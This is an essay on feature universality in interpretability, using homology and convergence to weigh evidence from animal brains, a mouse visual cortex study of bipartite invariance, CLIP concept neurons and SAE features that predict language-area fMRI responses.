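Homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. A human arm and a bat's wing both have one upper bone, two lower bones, a cluster of wrist bones and five digits because both species inherited this layout, so the similarity isn't evidence that throwing and flying require the same bones. Convergence is similarity that arose independently. Dolphins descend from land mammals, and ichthyosaurs, an extinct group of marine reptiles, descended from land reptiles. Both evolved streamlined bodies and a fin on the back, which their common ancestor didn't have. This is good evidence that fast swimming favours that shape.

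Eyes are a mixed case of independent evolution and shared inheritance. Humans and octopuses both have eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a retina, but their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had only simple light-sensitive organs. Their retinas also have different layouts. Human nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap that causes a blind spot, while octopus fibres run behind the cells and cause none. Eyes of this kind therefore evolved at least twice. But both animals build their eyes using versions of Pax6, a gene they inherited from that ancestor. Biologists have grown extra eyes on fruit flies by switching on the mouse version of the gene in other parts of the body. These were fly eyes, so the gene can start eye development without specifying the kind of eye.

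Two networks that differ only in their random seed are like this mixed case. Neither inherits features from the other, but they share an architecture, training data and an optimiser, much as the two animals share a gene. Two chatbots fine-tuned from the same base model are closer to true homology. Both start with the base model's features, so their agreement is not evidence of convergence.

### Neurons that recur across species

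Bereska and Gavves cite similar neural structures in different species as evidence for strong universality. Their source is *Neuroscience and Natural Abstractions*, a short note that Jan Kirchner posted online in 2023. Its main example is that fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond only to visual patterns at a particular angle. Kirchner adds that many neural phenomena are the best available solutions to the problems they solve, and that representations in capable artificial networks resemble those in brains.

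Shared ancestry weakens the list of species as evidence of convergence. Pigeons, turtles and macaques all descend from an early vertebrate that could already see, so they may have inherited these neurons, or the means of growing them. Finding them in a fourth vertebrate would add little. The fruit fly is more informative because it is much more distantly related, although the example of eyes shows that even flies and vertebrates can share some machinery. To establish convergence, a biologist would need evidence that the common ancestor lacked such neurons or that the two animals build them from different circuits, and Kirchner offers neither.

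The argument about best solutions is more promising because it gives a reason to expect convergence regardless of ancestry. Natural scenes are full of edges, and artificial networks trained on photographs learn Gabor filters, which detect edges. Since these networks did not inherit the filters from animals, edge detectors are probably a true case of convergence. The best evidence for this comes from the networks rather than from the number of species that have edge detectors.

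Kirchner also reaches a more cautious conclusion than Bereska and Gavves. The note lists differences between species as well as similarities. In cats and macaques, for example, neurons in the primary visual cortex form pinwheels, in which the preferred angle changes steadily around a central point. Mice have neurons tuned to angles but no pinwheels. Kirchner concludes that universality in biology "does not imply perfect replication of a given feature", and that species share broad principles rather than exact features. This is weak universality, but Bereska and Gavves cite the note directly beneath their definition of strong universality.

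### A prediction from 2020

Biologists knew about edge detectors first, so researchers knew to look for them in artificial networks. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that finding a feature in artificial networks first and then in brains would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. They tentatively mentioned one candidate, high-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine detail meets a smooth or blurred area. They attributed the suggestion to neuroscientists they had spoken to, and didn't specify an animal, a brain area or a result that would count as failure.

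A study of mice, which first appeared as a preprint in 2023, seems to fit. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, asked how much an image can change while a neuron keeps responding strongly. Nobody can show a mouse every possible image, so they used an artificial network to choose the most informative ones:

1. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice, for half a second each, and recorded thousands of neurons through a microscope. The neurons contained a protein that glows when they are active.
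2. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any image. On photographs that they had held back from training, its predictions had a median correlation of 0.71 with the real responses, after a correction for noise. This figure covers 33,714 neurons in 14 mice.
3. For each neuron, they adjusted the pixels of an image until the network predicted the strongest response it could find. Then they generated 20 variations on that image.
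4. They showed these images to the same neurons in the same mice and compared the real responses with the predicted ones.

The variations had to differ as much as possible while still exciting the neuron. To achieve this, the researchers adjusted all 20 images together to minimise

(1/20) · Σ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r*, 0) − λ · D

where rᵢ is the predicted response to image i, r* is the predicted response to the best image, and D is the distance between the two most similar variations. The first term penalises any image that falls below 85% of the best response. The second rewards variety, and λ sets how much variety counts. Using the smallest distance, rather than the average, stops the images from bunching into a few groups. Photographs alone would have been a poor substitute. The network predicted that only 0.006% of 41 million crops from photographs would reach the 85% level.

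### What the mice responded to

The variations worked nearly as well in living mice as the network had predicted. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, they produced an average of 75% of the response to the best image. As a control, Ding and colleagues made images that were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than the variations were, but differed from it in random ways. These produced only 55% of the response to the variations, so the network had found specific changes that a neuron tolerates.

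The 20 variations were almost identical for some neurons and looked like different crops of a single texture for others. Many neurons combined the two, with one part of their field of view responding only to a fixed pattern and the other to almost any crop of a particular texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance.

They tested this description by building new images from only a fixed patch and a random crop of texture. In the mice, these images produced 86% as much response as the original variations, while images made entirely of texture produced 31%. Masking the fixed pattern in the best image reduced the response to 74%, and masking the textured part reduced it to 33%.

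As in high-low frequency detectors, the two parts differ in their level of detail. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons from six mice, about 77% had finer detail in the textured part than in the fixed part, and about 5% had the reverse.

This could mean that the neurons respond to objects, which often have more detail than their backgrounds. To separate the two possibilities, the researchers took the outlines of birds from photographs and filled the bird and the background with stripes. In equal numbers of images, the two sets of stripes were the same, differed only in angle, differed only in spacing, or differed in both. They then used the predictive network to find the image that would most excite each neuron:

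| Difference between bird and background | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
| Spacing only | 39.2% |
| Angle only | 21.6% |
| Both | 38.3% |
| No boundary | 0.9% |

The textured part of a neuron's receptive field tended to line up with the finer stripes, whether they were on the bird or the background. The neurons therefore seem to respond to the change in detail itself. Similarly, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that artificial detectors can respond where the level of detail changes even if there is no object boundary.

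### How close is the match?

Ding and colleagues describe the mouse study as exploratory. They didn't design it to test the 2020 suggestion, and they mention high-low frequency detectors only when discussing their results, as a close parallel. The two groups weren't entirely separate, since the 2020 essay thanks Sophia Sanborn, one of the mouse study's 31 authors, for discussing its connections with neuroscience. Nobody had fixed in advance what would count as a match, so the resemblance could partly reflect selection, because comparing a finished brain study with a list of features from artificial networks gives many chances to find something similar.

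The two kinds of detector also differ in several ways:

| | InceptionV1 | Mouse visual cortex |
|---|---|---|
| How common | 15 neurons in one layer | About 77% of sampled neurons have finer detail in the textured part |
| Finer side | Fine detail in general | Crops of a particular texture |
| Smoother side | Coarse detail in general | A particular fixed pattern |
| Angles | Together cover the full circle | Not reported |
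| Wiring | Inputs for fine and coarse detail, in mirror-image positions | Unknown |

There are important differences in what the artificial detectors and the mouse neurons respond to. The same artificial detector can respond to both a microphone's mesh and the text of a watermark. The mouse neurons were more selective. Their response fell to 74% when the researchers swapped in a texture made for a different neuron, and to 55% when they replaced the fixed pattern with random patches of photographs. Because most of the sampled neurons share the difference in detail, it also looks more like a general tendency of this brain area than a sign of a small family of specialised detectors.

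Ding and colleagues examined some wiring in another dataset, which combines recordings from a mouse with a map of the connections between its neurons. On average, neurons tolerated more variation than the neurons that fed into them. The increase was 0.16 on the researchers' diversity scale, compared with 0.14 for pairs that were close enough to connect but didn't. The difference is small, and the analysis covered the connections made by only 19 neurons. It also doesn't show how any neuron combines fine and coarse detail, so the likeness to InceptionV1 is in features rather than circuits.

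### Could the method have created the match?

Ding and colleagues used a convolutional network to find a feature that researchers already knew from convolutional networks. This is a reason for suspicion, because the network might model any neuron using features that it learns easily.

Several checks make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers trained the network from random weights to predict the mice's responses, so its detectors couldn't have come from an image classifier. They also ran the same procedure on two textbook kinds of simulated neuron that respond to striped patches. The resulting images had hardly any difference in detail between the two parts, and most of the simulated neurons responded best to stripes without a boundary. Changing the predictive network's architecture or the way of generating images barely changed the results. Above all, the two-part images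 worked when shown to living mice.

However, the bird outlines filled with stripes were shown only to the predictive network, not to mice. The mice saw images with finer detail on one side, but nobody varied the difference in detail while keeping everything else the same. A more direct test would show mice the patterns that Schubert and colleagues used on InceptionV1, which vary both the angle of the boundary and the ratio between the two frequencies.

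If the match holds up, it is probably due at least partly to convergence. A mouse and an image classifier have no common ancestor, and laboratory mice don't grow up looking at photographs, so shared training data can't be the cause. Shared design might still contribute, since Ding and colleagues point out that convolutional networks were inspired by a theory of the visual cortex in which later stages combine simpler detectors from earlier ones. The feature may therefore have arisen independently in two systems with partly shared designs, much as eyes did in different animals.

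The discovery is also less surprising because psychologists had reported in 1986 that people can use differences in detail to tell an object from its background, often seeing the more detailed region as the object. The mouse result is encouraging evidence for shared features, but it falls short of the "extremely strong evidence" that Olah and colleagues had in mind. Because rats and mice are close relatives, finding the same neurons in rats would add little compared with finding them in octopuses.

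### Neurons for concepts

A well-known parallel between brains and artificial networks occurs at a much later stage of vision than edges and textures, which belong to the early stages. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, has neurons that respond to a concept in both pictures and writing. In its introduction to an interview with Olah, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours compared such neurons with the Halle Berry neuron and gave romance as an example of a concept they respond to.

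This likeness is striking, but it is weaker evidence of convergence than the mouse study. Researchers discovered the human neurons first, so they knew what they might find in CLIP. CLIP's training also directly rewards it for matching pictures with captions that people wrote, and it can learn human categories from those captions. In that case, the likeness comes from the captions rather than from an independent solution to the same problem.

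It is also hard to know how specific the human neurons are. Researchers can test an artificial neuron on millions of images, but they can show a patient only a limited number. A human neuron that seems to respond to one actress may therefore also respond to things nobody tested.

### Language models and language areas

Most comparisons between networks and brains test how well a network's activations predict brain activity, rather than looking for matching neurons. For example, researchers have found that vision models with more universal dimensions better predict responses in macaque cortex. Good predictions show that the network and the brain carry related information, but not which features they share.

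To find out which features are responsible, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used SAE features from a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. Eight English speakers had listened to 200 sentences, three times each, in a brain scanner. The scanner measured blood oxygen, which reflects neural activity, in small pieces of tissue called voxels. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the activation of every SAE feature and calculated surprisal, which measures how improbable the words were according to the model. They then selected a few useful features for each voxel, 18 on average, and tested how well these predicted the voxel's response to held-out sentences.

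The few selected features predicted the voxels about as well as the model's full activations did. The SAE had about 32,000 entries, arranged in five nested sets from the most general to the most detailed, and the general features explained brain responses best. Many of the same features were useful for all eight people. One that responds to descriptions of places helped to predict 156 of the 160 voxels chosen for their link with abstract sentences. (A feature can help by predicting a weaker response as well as a stronger one.)

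But a feature can predict brain activity without being a feature of the brain. Two of the features that Lepori and colleagues often found useful just tracked the number of tokens in a sentence. In voxels that respond most to hard-to-process sentences, the SAE features didn't significantly improve on surprisal alone. Each voxel also combines the activity of many neurons, so this method can't show that any particular neuron, or direction in the activity of a group of neurons, represents places.

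Language models are particularly weak evidence of convergence with human brains, because they learn from text that people wrote. A model that predicts this text well will probably pick up some of the ways people organise meaning, so its similarity to the brain's language areas comes partly from its training data. The similarity between InceptionV1 and a mouse brain doesn't come from training on anything mice produced.

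### Which version do brains bear on?

Strong universality covers only networks trained in similar ways, so none of these findings can confirm or refute it. A feature missing from mice would not be a counterexample, and neither are the missing pinwheels. Brains can support the strong claim only indirectly, because if the same feature arises in a mouse and in an image classifier, two similarly trained classifiers will very likely share it too. But this reasoning works for one feature at a time, and the best candidates all belong to early vision. Barez and colleagues define a strong version with one standard form of representation. If that version is extended to brains, it fits poorly with the differences between the mouse neurons and the artificial detectors.

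The findings bear mainly on weak universality, and to different degrees:

| Finding | Bearing on weak universality |
|---|---|
| Neurons tuned to angles in many species | Fairly strong support when combined with Gabor filters in networks, but much weaker alone, because related species may have inherited them |
| Neurons for differences in detail in mice | Moderate support for a shared principle, with different details in mice and networks |
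| Concept neurons in people and CLIP | Weak support, because CLIP learned from human captions |
| SAE features that predict language areas | Weak support, because the model learned from human text and each voxel combines many neurons |

All four findings concern features, so they don't show whether brains and networks also share circuits. Researchers could test this in the mouse neurons, because they already know how several artificial networks build their high-low frequency detectors. If mice use the same circuit, the inputs to each of these neurons should have the same mirror-image arrangement. Ding and colleagues expect more complete maps of the mouse's connections to let them study how several inputs together produce a two-part neuron.
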